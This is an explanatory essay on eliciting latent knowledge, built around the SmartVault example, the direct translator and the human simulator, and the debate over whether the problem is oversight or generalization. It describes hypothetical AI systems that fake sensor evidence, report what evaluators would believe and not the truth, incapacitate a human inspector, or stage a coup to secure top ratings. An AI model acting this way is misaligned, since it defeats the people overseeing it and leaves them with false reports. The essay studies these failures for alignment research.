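# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: Oversight Problem or Generalization Problem?

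## The reporter problem and the two kinds of research

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The task is to train a system to report what it has worked out about the world, even when people cannot check the answers. Latent knowledge is whatever a model has worked out but does not show in its ordinary outputs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem and gave it its usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

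Researchers disagree about whether eliciting latent knowledge is a problem of oversight, the work of giving AI systems correct feedback, or of generalization, the study of how trained behavior carries over to new cases. The example at the start of the 2021 report shows why both labels are appealing.

### The vault and the predictor

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators (the locks, motors and other parts that a computer can move), and in the right combination they can stop even a very sophisticated thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators, so they build an AI system to do it.

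The core of that system is the predictor. It takes in what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault could take, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault takes them. People watch some of these predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then looks for an action sequence whose predicted video would get a high rating, and the vault carries it out. Many of the sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. At first this does not seem to matter much, because a person can still look at the result.

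A video may show a diamond on its pedestal because the plan kept the thief out, because a convincing fake is in its place, or because the camera is showing an old picture of the room. The ratings depend only on the video, so they don't steer the search toward plans that protect the diamond over plans that only appear to.

Christiano and colleagues accept that more cameras would help, but they do not want to depend on them. Extra sensors may stop working as a safeguard once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. Sending a person to look in the room only adds another sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates that person and writes their report.

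The proposal is to get the information from the predictor. Suppose a thief is going to tamper with the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond while the thief carries it off. To do so, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. In that limited sense, it "knows" about the theft. The proposal includes no formal definition of knowledge, only signs of it that would satisfy most people: the question is about something concrete in the world, some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks that thing, and the model predicts better as a result.

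Some evidence suggests that real models have this kind of knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, an August 2026 paper that still uses the vocabulary of the 2021 report, collects several findings, including that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. It treats such results as a sign that models often have the relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

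*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" to mean hidden from whoever is asking the questions. In one of its examples, a drone streams its camera and lidar (laser rangefinder) data to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone's model but cannot interpret the lidar points, while the model may estimate the objects' sizes and distances well. Similarly, the vault's owner can see the video and even the list of actions but still cannot tell what the actions did.

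### The reporter

Christiano and colleagues picture a predictor that first infers what is happening and then turns the result into a video, though a real network need not divide so neatly into two steps. The reporter is an additional output on the same network that uses the first step to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest reporter would be enough to solve the vault problem, because the people rating plans could reject any plan for which it answered "no", without finding out how the theft would have worked.

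*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers only questions with clear answers. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, anyone who knew the facts would agree that it is gone. The paper sets aside puzzles such as whether the original diamond would still be there if a thief replaced it one carbon atom at a time over many years, because people could argue about the answer. The difficulty it isolates is that nobody watching the screen can verify the right answer, even when the question is clear and doesn't depend on disputed values.

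Researchers could first try to train a reporter by having people label situations they understand. They would let a weak AI operate the actuators, so that whatever happens, including any clumsy attempt at tampering, is obvious from the video and the actions. They would train the reporter on people's answers about those situations, then ask it about the plans of a much stronger AI. This relies on easy-to-hard generalization, in which behavior learned on cases people can label carries over to cases they cannot.

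*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this approach plausible at first sight, since the predictor already has to understand the scene, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. But there is another way to answer every training question correctly.

### Two Bayes nets

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses Bayes nets to model how the predictor reasons and how a person reasons. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes represent things that might be true. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it directly influences, and each node has probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference is using the values of the observed nodes to work out how likely everything else in the net is.

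Suppose the owner believes that on one night in a hundred a thief takes the diamond in full view, and that on one night in ten thousand a thief takes it while the camera shows a false picture. Tonight the video shows the diamond in place. That rules out a theft in full view and leaves a chance of about one in ten thousand that the diamond is gone, so "Yes, it's there" is the sensible answer. Now suppose the predictor's net has a node that the owner's lacks, for what the action sequence does to the camera's wiring. Tonight's actions put a false picture on the feed, and with that node filled in, the probability of a hidden theft might be 95 percent given the same video.

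The predictor's net in the 2021 report is a far larger version of this. Its nodes range from "Is the diamond in the room?" to the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers the rest, and outputs the second part of the video. The person has a different net. After seeing the whole video and the actions, the person fills in that net as well as possible and reads the answer to the question off the relevant nodes.

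One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts what the predictor has inferred into the person's terms. The person has a node for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor may instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the person's node accordingly.

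The other reporter, the human simulator, ignores nearly everything the predictor has inferred and uses only the video and the actions. It runs the person's own inference on that evidence and gives the answer the person would believe. Christiano and colleagues describe the first reporter as filling in what the human *should* believe and the human simulator as filling in what the human *would* believe.

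Training cannot easily separate the direct translator from the human simulator because both can match the training labels. Let *s* be everything the predictor has inferred, *v* the video and *a* the actions. For a given question, the direct translator computes a translation *T*(*s*), and the human simulator computes *H*(*v*, *a*), the inference a person would make. The labels come from people who watched the video and looked at the actions, so each label is also *H*(*v*, *a*). The human simulator therefore matches every label, and the direct translator matches a label whenever the predictor and the person agree about the facts. On a dataset where the predictor and the person are always right, neither reporter makes errors, so the training objective, which counts errors, scores them equally.

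If the people labeling the data make even one mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. The authors mostly set this aside because they think there are plausible ways to make label errors very rare, and that the problem is hard enough without such errors.

Nobody can yet write down *T* in general. The report's intuition is that both nets predict well because both somehow correspond to reality, so a translation should go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the person's net. This is more a hope than a method, and making it precise is harder under ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a model uses to represent the world and the concepts people use. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

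An obvious objection is that no neural network is literally a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, but they are building a counterexample. They want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so a single coherent case in which the method could fail is enough to count against it. They add that it would be odd for a method to succeed with a messy, realistic predictor and fail with a tidy one. This reply seems fair, but the argument shows only that the labels leave the choice between the two reporters open, not that training would pick the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues say only that "it's not obvious which one" would be found by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors.

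### Three nights at the vault

The difference between the reporters is easiest to see when both answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" on three different nights.

| Night | Where the diamond is | What the camera shows | Label a viewer would give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | On its pedestal | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | In a thief's bag | A thief taking it | No | No | No |
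| Undetectable theft | In a thief's bag | The diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The human simulator's column is identical to the viewer's. On the ordinary night and during the obvious theft, the viewer is right, so the simulator is too. The two reporters differ only on the undetectable theft, where the viewer can't provide a correct label. Without that night, both reporters fit the training data equally well. Including it with the viewer's label would make training penalize the direct translator's correct answer.

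Friedl and colleagues point out that developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on something they do not observe. They illustrate this with an AI that answers questions about weather reports. The reports list temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so developers can check answers about those. The AI may well be able to infer from these readings whether the sun was out, but the reports don't record sunshine, so developers have nothing to check that answer against. Several proposals try to obtain correct labels for more of the difficult cases by changing who does the labeling or what help they get.

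A vault whose reporter is a human simulator is no safer than one with no reporter. The raters ask whether the diamond is there, the reporter answers "yes", and they approve the plan. The search still selects plans that would fool a person, and the reporter now gives a reassuring answer about each one.

None of this requires an AI with a motive to lie. The human simulator has learned a rule that fits all its training data but gives the wrong answer in some cases the data did not cover. Plenty of other rules fit the data too. For example, a reporter could answer correctly in every year except 2022 and say "banana" throughout 2022. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets that rule aside, on the expectation that ordinary training practice will discourage anything so arbitrary. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because the labels record what people said, so predicting what a person would say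 is not an arbitrary rule.

### Oversight work and generalization work

Two kinds of research could address the undetectable theft.

Oversight research aims to give AI systems correct evaluations, especially where people cannot judge the output unaided. Much of it is called scalable oversight, which strengthens the overseer, often with AI help, so that they can still evaluate systems as those systems become more capable. In a typical method, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Generalization research aims to predict and shape how a trained system behaves on cases its training did not cover.

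In the vault example, the oversight researcher wants a correct label for the night of the undetectable theft. The generalization researcher accepts that this night will have no label and wants a reporter trained on the other two nights to output "no" for it.

The contrast took its current form in late 2023, after OpenAI researchers published a paper on weak-to-strong generalization. In that method, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will become more accurate than the labels. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) compared this method with scalable oversight in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Ordinary machine learning works well when the labeler is more capable than the model. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to restore that condition by making the overseer stronger, while those working on weak-to-strong generalization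 accept a weak overseer and try to make the model learn the right thing from imperfect labels. Radhakrishnan and colleagues called these "two orthogonal approaches to the same problem" and wanted researchers to mix them freely.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, illustrated the generalization side with an example very close to the reporter. People want a large model to tell the truth on hard questions they cannot answer, so they train it on questions they can answer and hope it generalizes the concept of truth. Leike was uneasy about depending on this. Without ground truth for the hard questions, he wrote, the developer is to some extent taking a "leap of faith on generalization".

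Recent work still uses this pairing. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as the two general approaches to aligning superhuman systems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply a similar division to the problem of training AI agents to do alignment research that people cannot reliably grade. They define generalization as training agents on tasks that are easier to supervise and relying on transfer to the tasks that matter, and scalable oversight as improving the reward signal on the tasks that matter, for instance by breaking them into parts that people can judge. They point out that anyone who relies on transfer has to predict how the system will generalize, because nobody can grade its performance on the hard task directly, and this applies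 to the reporter as well.

There are other ways to divide the field. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, written as he came back to lead the organization, sorts most current alignment research into three categories: understanding and shaping generalization, preventing malicious behavior, and detecting misalignment. Generalization has its own category there, but no category is called oversight. The two-way division is a convention that many people find useful, though some problems may not fit neatly on one side.

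Another version of it uses two older terms, outer and inner alignment. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay Evan Hubinger adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes outer alignment as "the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than you are". Hubinger says the lack of ground truth makes this hard. Developers can find and fix a fault when a person can read a record of what a model did and see whether anything is wrong with it, but not when the model's actions are too complex to follow and its errors too subtle to catch. He describes inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models do not generalize in misaligned ways. A model should behave well for the right reasons in the situations people can check, so that they can be confident about the situations they can't.

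Hubinger thought in November 2025 that the first of these problems had not really arrived, since people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it. The second had, but only in an easy form, because the misaligned behavior that had turned up so far was easy to spot. (His list of research directions keeps scalable oversight and the science of generalization as separate entries.)

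These definitions are narrower than the traditional ones. Christiano and colleagues used "outer alignment" to mean constructing a reward signal that people would be happy for an AI to maximize, and "inner alignment" to mean ensuring that the trained AI actually pursues the desirable goal rather than merely behaving well during training. They expected a solution to ELK to help with both, and were more confident about outer alignment.

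The undetectable theft fits both of Hubinger's descriptions. It is an outer alignment problem as he describes it because the owner is overseeing a system whose plans are too complex to follow, and has no ground truth about the diamond. It is also a failure of inner alignment in his sense, because the human simulator gives correct answers for the wrong reason where people can check, and gives wrong answers where they can't.

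A single paper can describe ELK both ways within a few sentences. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), a study of methods for reading the internals of language models, introduces ELK as an approach "for scalable oversight". It then identifies the main difficulty as finding patterns inside a model that generalize reliably to questions whose answers people cannot verify. Each description is reasonable on its own, since the reporter exists to inform overseers but fails by generalizing badly. That leaves it unclear whether the reporter belongs to oversight research or generalization research.

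## The view that eliciting latent knowledge is oversight work

The case for calling ELK oversight work starts with how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) planned to use the reporter, which many early readers found unclear. One reviewer of ARC's announcement recalled people asking whether ELK was the whole alignment problem and, if not, what else they would need to solve. Someone asked ARC about its plans in a forum thread, *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, and Christiano replied.

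He wrote that ARC hopes to train AI systems according to how much people like the actions the systems propose. If the people judging know everything the model knows, "this is just RLHF". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. It works only if people can tell which output is better. ELK is meant for cases where they can't. Once the reporter has supplied the missing fact, training continues as before.

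### What evaluators lack

In an interview with Daniel Filan, published in the same month as the 2021 report, Christiano gave the example of an AI that writes an infrastructure bill. Searching through possible bills is the easier part, since more computing power allows more search. The hard part is predicting which of two bills is better, and even a thousand people reading them might not be able to tell.

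Waiting for the results helps people judge what an AI has done, up to a point. Christiano compared three ways of judging an email that an AI writes to a friend: reading the draft, reading the whole exchange after the friend replies, and looking back three years later at how the friendship turned out. A longer wait leaves people less to predict, but it also gives the AI more room to manipulate the evidence they will use to judge it. The vault's owner already judges the plan by its results, and sees those results in a video that the plan has faked.

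### Narrow elicitation

The missing facts can be very plain. Christiano and colleagues call their restriction to questions with clear answers "narrow" elicitation. The questions must already mean something to the person asking, so the AI doesn't have to teach people new concepts. The researchers also accept that important things may happen that people cannot ask about.

They most want to know why things look the way they do. Suppose an AI predicts a future in which people appear safe and happy. The simple explanation is that the AI met people's needs, they went on living normally, and working cameras recorded it. But the same pictures could come from a camera pointed at a screen, from actors, from automata built to look human, or from the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. A narrow reporter has to distinguish the simple explanation from the others, but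 it doesn't have to identify which of the others is true. If a kidnapper has replaced someone with a double, the reporter may even put the resemblance down to chance. That is a poor explanation, but the owner still learns from it that this is not the same person as yesterday.

How much the reporter must reveal depends on what people already believe about causes. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Even if tiny machines in his brain nudged him toward 7, "randomness" is still an acceptable explanation, because people have no more detailed theory of how he chose. But if she asks him for the capital of France, people believe he learned the answer and remembers it. If a machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain is making him say "Paris", then "he learned it in school" is false.

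When a question has no clear answer, it may help to ask about an earlier stage. An AI told to create a strawberry from scratch might produce an object that people could argue about endlessly, disagreeing over whether it is a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues would ask where the object came from. An ordinary strawberry comes from a line of plants and seeds that goes back to before the AI did anything strange. An object assembled from atoms has no such history, and people can learn this from a reporter without settling what counts as a strawberry.

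### From simple answers to a utility function

This may seem too little to guide a powerful AI. To choose between actions, the AI needs something like a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. The obvious question to ask it, "How good are the consequences of this action?", is not narrow, because over long periods the answer may depend on concepts nobody has yet, such as those needed to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally.

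In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to define the scores using only narrow answers. It relies on delegation:

1. The AI considers many actions, each leading to a possible world. Most of these worlds contain people the owner might trust to make decisions, usually the owner's own near-future self.
2. The owner compares these people by asking narrow questions about what happens to them. One candidate might be the owner tomorrow if the AI locks the door, and another the owner tomorrow if it doesn't. If the second missed a meal and the first didn't, the owner will probably prefer the first.
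3. The owner picks a favorite from all the worlds under consideration. Call this person *H*₁.
4. *H*₁ picks a favorite, *H*₂, from the same set of worlds and by the same method. Because *H*₁ is still in the future, the AI has to predict what *H*₁ would choose.
5. *H*₂ picks *H*₃, and so on for a long time. The AI then takes the action it predicts the final delegate would like best.

The utility of an action is therefore how much the final delegate likes it. Today's owner only has to evaluate what happens to a possible delegate over the next day or so, not the distant future. Later delegates, who have had much longer to learn and think, answer the large questions. Everyday questions, such as whether people are alive and healthy, should also stay easy as long as things go well, and if the answers ever become unclear, something has already gone wrong.

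No AI could predict in detail what such distant delegates will think, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it only needs to keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf, and hold that influence until they work out what they want. For most of this, it needs to know little more than that future people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless. Small mistakes could also add up along the chain of delegates, but people already run that risk, since their choices each day shape the people who will make the next day's choices.

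The scheme needs some large assumptions. Keeping people safe and reasonably happy has to be fairly easy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence, and people have to be content with AI systems that mostly wait for them to decide what is good. Because the future is uncertain, each delegate chooses between probability distributions over people, and the scheme does not specify how to combine the preferences of everyone who might be choosing. It is also unclear whether the AI could answer the conditional questions the scheme relies on, such as what the owner would say next week if the AI did one thing now and another later.

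Manipulation is a more serious problem because narrow questions may not reveal it. Suppose someone who wants as many paperclips as possible shows the owner a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the owner decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them, having seemed well throughout. The proposed remedy is to consider other versions of the owner who saw different advertisements. The owner had no strong preference beforehand about which one to watch, and nearly all the other versions think a future of paperclips is bad, so the judgment of the one version who likes it should not be decisive.

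Averaging over versions of the owner can go wrong if most of them reason badly. For example, if most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, most versions of the owner would be mad, and the average would favor their conclusions. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those people have always lived in. That is sensible, but deciding which conditions are similar enough goes beyond the simple factual questions the scheme started with.

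They present the construction as an illustration of why narrow answers might be enough, and it leaves too many open questions to be much more than that. But the oversight view doesn't depend on it. Even if the delegation scheme fails, an honest reporter can tell the vault's owner which plans end with a fake on the pedestal. The failure would only take away the larger hope that answers of this kind are all the help evaluators will need from the AI.

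### What debate and amplification left over

The history of the problem also supports the oversight view. Before ELK, Christiano worked on debate and on amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by giving parts of them to AI assistants. He described both to Filan as ways for AI to help people evaluate AI behavior, and ELK came out of thinking about what these methods would miss.

They are best suited to an AI whose beliefs people can read. Such an AI starts with some facts and derives new ones by rules of inference. A person who can see all the facts it had after *n* − 1 steps has a much better chance of checking the fact it proposes at step *n*. Training can then reward the AI for accurately stating conclusions that it would otherwise only have acted on.

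But a neural network doesn't derive everything it knows. Breaking "What is the height of the Eiffel Tower?" into smaller questions never produces the height, because someone eventually has to look it up. Gradient descent puts many such facts into a network directly. People who wanted to recover them by dividing up the work would have to go through the training data themselves. In amplification, the trained AI is also supposed to be able to do each of the smaller tasks, but an AI that knows the height may not know how to look it up.

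To deal with this, Christiano turned to imitative generalization, a method in which training produces a reference manual. People assume the manual is correct and use it to try to make the predictions that the network would have made, and gradient descent adjusts the manual until their predictions are good. The height of the Eiffel Tower can go in the manual, but a simulation of atoms described by a billion numbers is much harder to include. Searching for a text that long is difficult, and people given it could say where the atoms are, but, as Christiano told Filan, "they can't tell you where the humans are".

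The reporter has to find the humans among the atoms. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) standard test case for ELK therefore assumes that people have already had help. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of a contest for new ideas, AI assistants have run experiments and weighed arguments on the humans' behalf, within a limited computing budget, and the predictor still represents facts that people don't know.

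### Sorting research by what it delivers

Christiano and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to show where ELK would fit in a complete plan. An AI called Cakey learns by baking cakes and getting a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious they are. Eventually it becomes smart enough to stage a coup and force everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever.

To get Cakey's skills without the coup, developers would first use imitative generalization and amplification to find instructions that let a person with AI help bake equally delicious cakes. The best instructions might be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". The second step is ELK, which connects the simulation to things people care about, such as whether anyone in it is alive. A person could then score predicted futures using a procedure like the delegation scheme, and developers would use the scores to train a new AI. The authors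 believe that much of the plan's difficulty lies in the ELK step.

The plan ends in a reward signal, so it is a plan for outer alignment in these authors' sense. They quote the alignment researcher John Wentworth's similar view that outer alignment is "mostly the pointer problem". The pointer problem is to work out what the variables in one model of the world correspond to in another model or in the world itself, and they consider it essentially the same as the ontology problem behind ELK. People surveying the field have also listed ELK, with debate and amplification, as a scalable oversight proposal within outer alignment. They reason that a solution would fully inform the overseer about the consequences of a model's actions, so they could give correct feedback.

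This classification is based on what the research delivers. If success would give overseers more accurate evaluations, the project is oversight work, whatever methods it uses. Another commenter in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* similarly called ELK "a component of getting good human feedback". People usually classify applied research this way. For example, developing a better tumor scanner counts as medical research, even if most of the work is on magnets.

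This view makes oversight work a broad category. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing, also counts whenever its purpose is to tell evaluators what a model knows. Christiano told Filan that he did not expect the problems to divide cleanly into outer and inner alignment, and that he thought of the outer ones more as useful warm-up problems.

### Does the purpose explain the difficulty?

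The main objection is that a tool's purpose doesn't tell you what makes it hard to build. Knowing that an MRI scanner is used for medical research, for example, doesn't help anyone fix its magnet. The Alignment Research Center told contestants that better data alone probably couldn't solve ELK, and that they would probably have to "open up the black box" and add something to the training objective that depends on the model's structure as well as its behavior. Christiano and colleagues also expect the techniques that solve ELK to help with AI systems that behave well in training and seek power later. In both cases, an honest policy and a bad one do equally well in training, and developers need a way to favor the honest one. Researchers who relied on the term "oversight" to decide where to look for a solution might spend years improving labels.

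A defender could answer that labels are part of the difficulty, since mistakes in them favor the human simulator. Someone training on a billion examples might need an error rate below one in a billion, and labeling that carefully is oversight work. But even with perfect labels, the two reporters would fit the training data equally well.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* gives a better answer. It separates finding a good objective from making sure a model robustly pursues it. To isolate the first problem, Christiano supposes that no single decision can do much harm. As he explained to Filan, developers in that situation can keep retraining the system as it acts. The system may behave badly for a while in new situations, but those cases go into the training data and its behavior improves, provided the developers have a good reward function.

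In the vault example, this means replacing the diamond with a thousand cheap stones, so that losing one hardly matters. Suppose the reporter gives a wrong answer because the lighting in the room has changed. This is an ordinary failure of generalization, and the owner can fix it by correcting the label and retraining the reporter. After an undetectable theft, though, the owner labels the stone as safe from the video. Retraining then teaches the reporter to repeat the mistake, and more nights of data reinforce it. The problem remains even when each mistake does little harm and the owner can retrain freely, because the owner never gets a correct evaluation of these thefts to train on.

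That is a strong reason to describe what is missing as evaluation, but it doesn't explain how to build a reporter that can supply it. The owner will never get a correct label for the undetectable theft, however long they wait, so the reporter can answer correctly only by generalizing from what it learned on other nights. When stakes are low, developers can fix the generalization failures they see, but they can't see a wrong answer about an undetectable theft.

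## The view that eliciting latent knowledge is generalization work

On the view that ELK is generalization work, the whole difficulty is generalizing from nights the owner can label to undetectable thefts, and the owner's plans for using the answer don't make that easier. Christiano himself made the strongest case for this view in posts from 2021, some months before the report that named ELK.

### The naive strategy

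Suppose someone trains an AI to make money and also to answer questions about what is happening in the world. The AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, and it expects the merger because it has inferred that executives of the companies have been in talks for a month. Its owner wants it to report whatever it knows about the world that helped it do the job, including the merger and the talks, but isn't asking it to explain its decision.

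The naive training strategy, as Christiano called it, is to pick questions that people can answer reliably, train the AI on their answers, and then ask it everything else. Christiano and colleagues' first proposal for training the vault's reporter is the same strategy, under the heading "generalize from easy questions to hard questions".

Training of this kind could produce either of two policies. The intended policy answers honestly by translating the AI's model of the world into ordinary language. The instrumental policy gives whatever answers score well in training, so it is honest only where honesty scores well. In later vocabulary, the intended policy is the direct translator, and the human simulator is the simplest form of the instrumental policy. Changing the training objective doesn't remove the instrumental policy, which will still answer badly wherever people can't tell a good answer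 from a bad one. For example, if people compare pairs of answers instead of writing their own, the AI can learn to predict the comparisons.

Optimists about generalization expect training to find the intended policy. This view has some intuitive appeal, because "answer as well as you can" sounds like a simpler rule than a detailed imitation of a person. After seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists among them were counting on something like this. But many alignment researchers thought the project was hopeless. Christiano disagreed with them mostly about method, since he wanted to find the simplest case in which the strategy fails before concluding that the problem was hard.

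One reason for doubt is that predicting a labeler's answers may be simpler than answering honestly, because a capable AI may already have a model of people. To answer honestly, it needs rules for turning its own concepts into language, and those rules have to capture what all the words mean. To predict what a labeler will write, it only has to find the labeler in its model of the world. In Christiano's made-up figures, the model of the world takes a trillion bits, honest answers take another 10,000, and predicted human answers take only another 1,000. Suppose training favored simplicity so strictly that every extra bit halved a policy's chances. The honest policy's extra 9,000 bits would then make it 2^9,000 times less likely, even though they are tiny next to a trillion. Real training is not that strict, but a weaker preference for simplicity could still determine which of two policies is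 learned when both fit the data equally well.

### Two models of the same world

Christiano then described a version of the problem that arises even if the AI has no other use for a model of people. It needs a little notation. The human's model of the world has four parts:

- *S* is the set of possible courses of events, such as all the ways that solid objects might move around a room.
- *P* gives the probability of each course of events.
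- *Ω* is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- *O* gives the observation that each course of events would produce.

A further function, Answer, takes a question and a probability distribution over *S* and returns an answer in ordinary language. An idealized person who observes *ω* works out how likely each course of events *s* is, given that observation, and then applies Answer to the result:

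HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))

The AI has its own *S*′, *P*′ and *O*′, and shares only the observations. Its model may contain small parts that drift together and apart instead of solid objects, so "How many objects are in the bag?" has no meaning in it until something groups the parts. A correspondence, *c*, does this by turning each course of events in the AI's model into one in the human's. The honest answer is then:

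IntendedAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = *ω*)))

HumanAnswer is the human simulator and IntendedAnswer is the direct translator. On the night of the false camera feed, *ω* is the video and the list of actions. HumanAnswer applies Answer to the owner's estimate of a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a hidden theft and returns "yes". IntendedAnswer applies Answer to the predictor's estimate of a 95 percent chance, which *c* translates into the owner's terms, and returns "no".

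HumanAnswer is also a kind of translation, though an indirect one. It uses what the AI has worked out to generate the video that would result, then gives the answer a person would infer from that video. If there is a cat in the room, HumanAnswer and *c* give the same result. If someone has hacked the camera to show a cat, *c* gives "hacked camera", while HumanAnswer gives "cat".

Even a perfect *c* loses some information. If the AI keeps track of bacteria and the human has never heard of them, *c* leaves them out, and Alice's illness looks like bad luck. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem. He came to think it was probably manageable, because events that people can't understand do harm only through consequences they can understand. He therefore saw the choice between the two functions as the harder part.

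A human simulator may be easier to learn than a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues give an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The AI's model tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that behave in typical ways, such as staying still or moving diagonally. Each kind of object is an exact pattern of cells. A direct translator has to store those patterns, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells in them. A human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, and that description grows more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the human simulator could be both simpler and faster to run.

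Christiano was not very confident in the general argument, and he said that people don't really think the way the setup assumes. He also looked for ways around it. A small change to the hack might leave a visible glitch in the picture, and the indirect route's answer would then jump from "cat" to "hacked camera", although hardly anything had changed in the AI's model. *c* would give the answer "hacked camera" both times. Training could therefore favor translations whose answers change smoothly, but he could not find a way to make this work, mainly because it is hard to tell which states of the AI's model are close together without already having a translation.

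### A model that knows French

Researchers can start testing optimism about generalization without a superhuman AI. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed an experiment with a language model like GPT-3, which has learned to predict both English and French text without a large set of translations. The supervisors, who speak no French, want it to answer questions in English about French sentences.

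Christiano split the questions into a few categories. The supervisors can check grammar in a textbook and the meanings of words in a dictionary, but they can't check tone, such as whether a writer seems angry or sad. The model knows something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. The experimenters train the model to answer questions about grammar and meaning accurately, then test it on questions about tone.

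| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Tested only |

Bilingual speakers grade the answers about tone and, unlike the vault's owner, can find out whether the reporter was right. Because tone may be harder than grammar, Christiano suggested comparing two models on the same category after training only one of them on it.

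The middle row of the table is optional. When asked whether the author is angry or sad, the model might reply that *en colère* means "angry". Someone who knows no French can see that this doesn't answer the question. A reply that a particular word makes sadness more likely is the right kind of answer, whether or not it is true. Training against the first kind of reply leaves models that either tell the truth or give convincing false answers. Telling the truth everywhere might be easiest for the model to learn, because it already has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions.

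Christiano guessed that training on two categories alone would fail, and that adding the plausibility training would make success much more likely. He still put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50 percent. One commenter was more than 80 percent confident that the result would be negative.

Three categories is very few, since machine learning usually generalizes best from many varied examples. Christiano wanted to keep the number small because he thought the real problem would look similar. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On harder ones, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and on the hardest, people never get the right answer. Developers could train on the first three groups and would need the model to generalize to the fourth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries something similar. It tells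 a model during training how good the oversight is, across a range of levels, and in deployment asks for the behavior that would suit an ideal evaluator.

The experiment separates two ways a model can fail on new cases. It may be unable to understand tone, or it may use tone to predict text but give false answers about it because the habit of reporting its latent knowledge has not carried over. For that reason, Christiano was skeptical of anyone who accepted that current models fail such tests but expected later ones to pass just because they were smarter.

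He pointed out weaknesses in the analogy. The model has probably read many honest explanations of French by people who know the language, and few convincing false ones, so it might learn honesty for a reason that would not apply to things no human knows. A better test would be a program that plays StarCraft and explains the game to people without having read anything about it. He also didn't expect the instrumental policy to appear in models like GPT-3. If the experiment failed, that would therefore suggest a more ordinary fault, and if it succeeded, the human simulator would be the main remaining reason for pessimism. Either way, the experiment would measure how honesty generalizes in models that are probably not yet simulating their graders. Researchers have since trained models to report honestly on themselves and measured how far that honesty generalizes.

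### Reports and decisions

Christiano thought honesty was more likely than good decision-making to generalize from easy cases to hard ones. In a reply to comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he explained that honest translation from an AI's model of the world to a person's has "a uniform intended behavior", while decisions do not.

In the vault example, the single function *c* gives the right answer whether the diamond is on a pedestal or in a bag. No comparable rule determines what the vault should do. The right response to a thief at the door may be useless against a thief in the ventilation shaft, and success against the first gives little reason to expect success against the second.

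This is a good reason to study reporters before planners, but it doesn't favor the direct translator over HumanAnswer, which is also a single function that works the same way every night. Uniformity rules out arbitrary reporters, such as one that outputs "banana" throughout 2022, but it doesn't distinguish between the two that matter.

### Sorting research by what makes it hard

The oversight view classifies research by what it delivers. The generalization view classifies it by what makes the problem hard.

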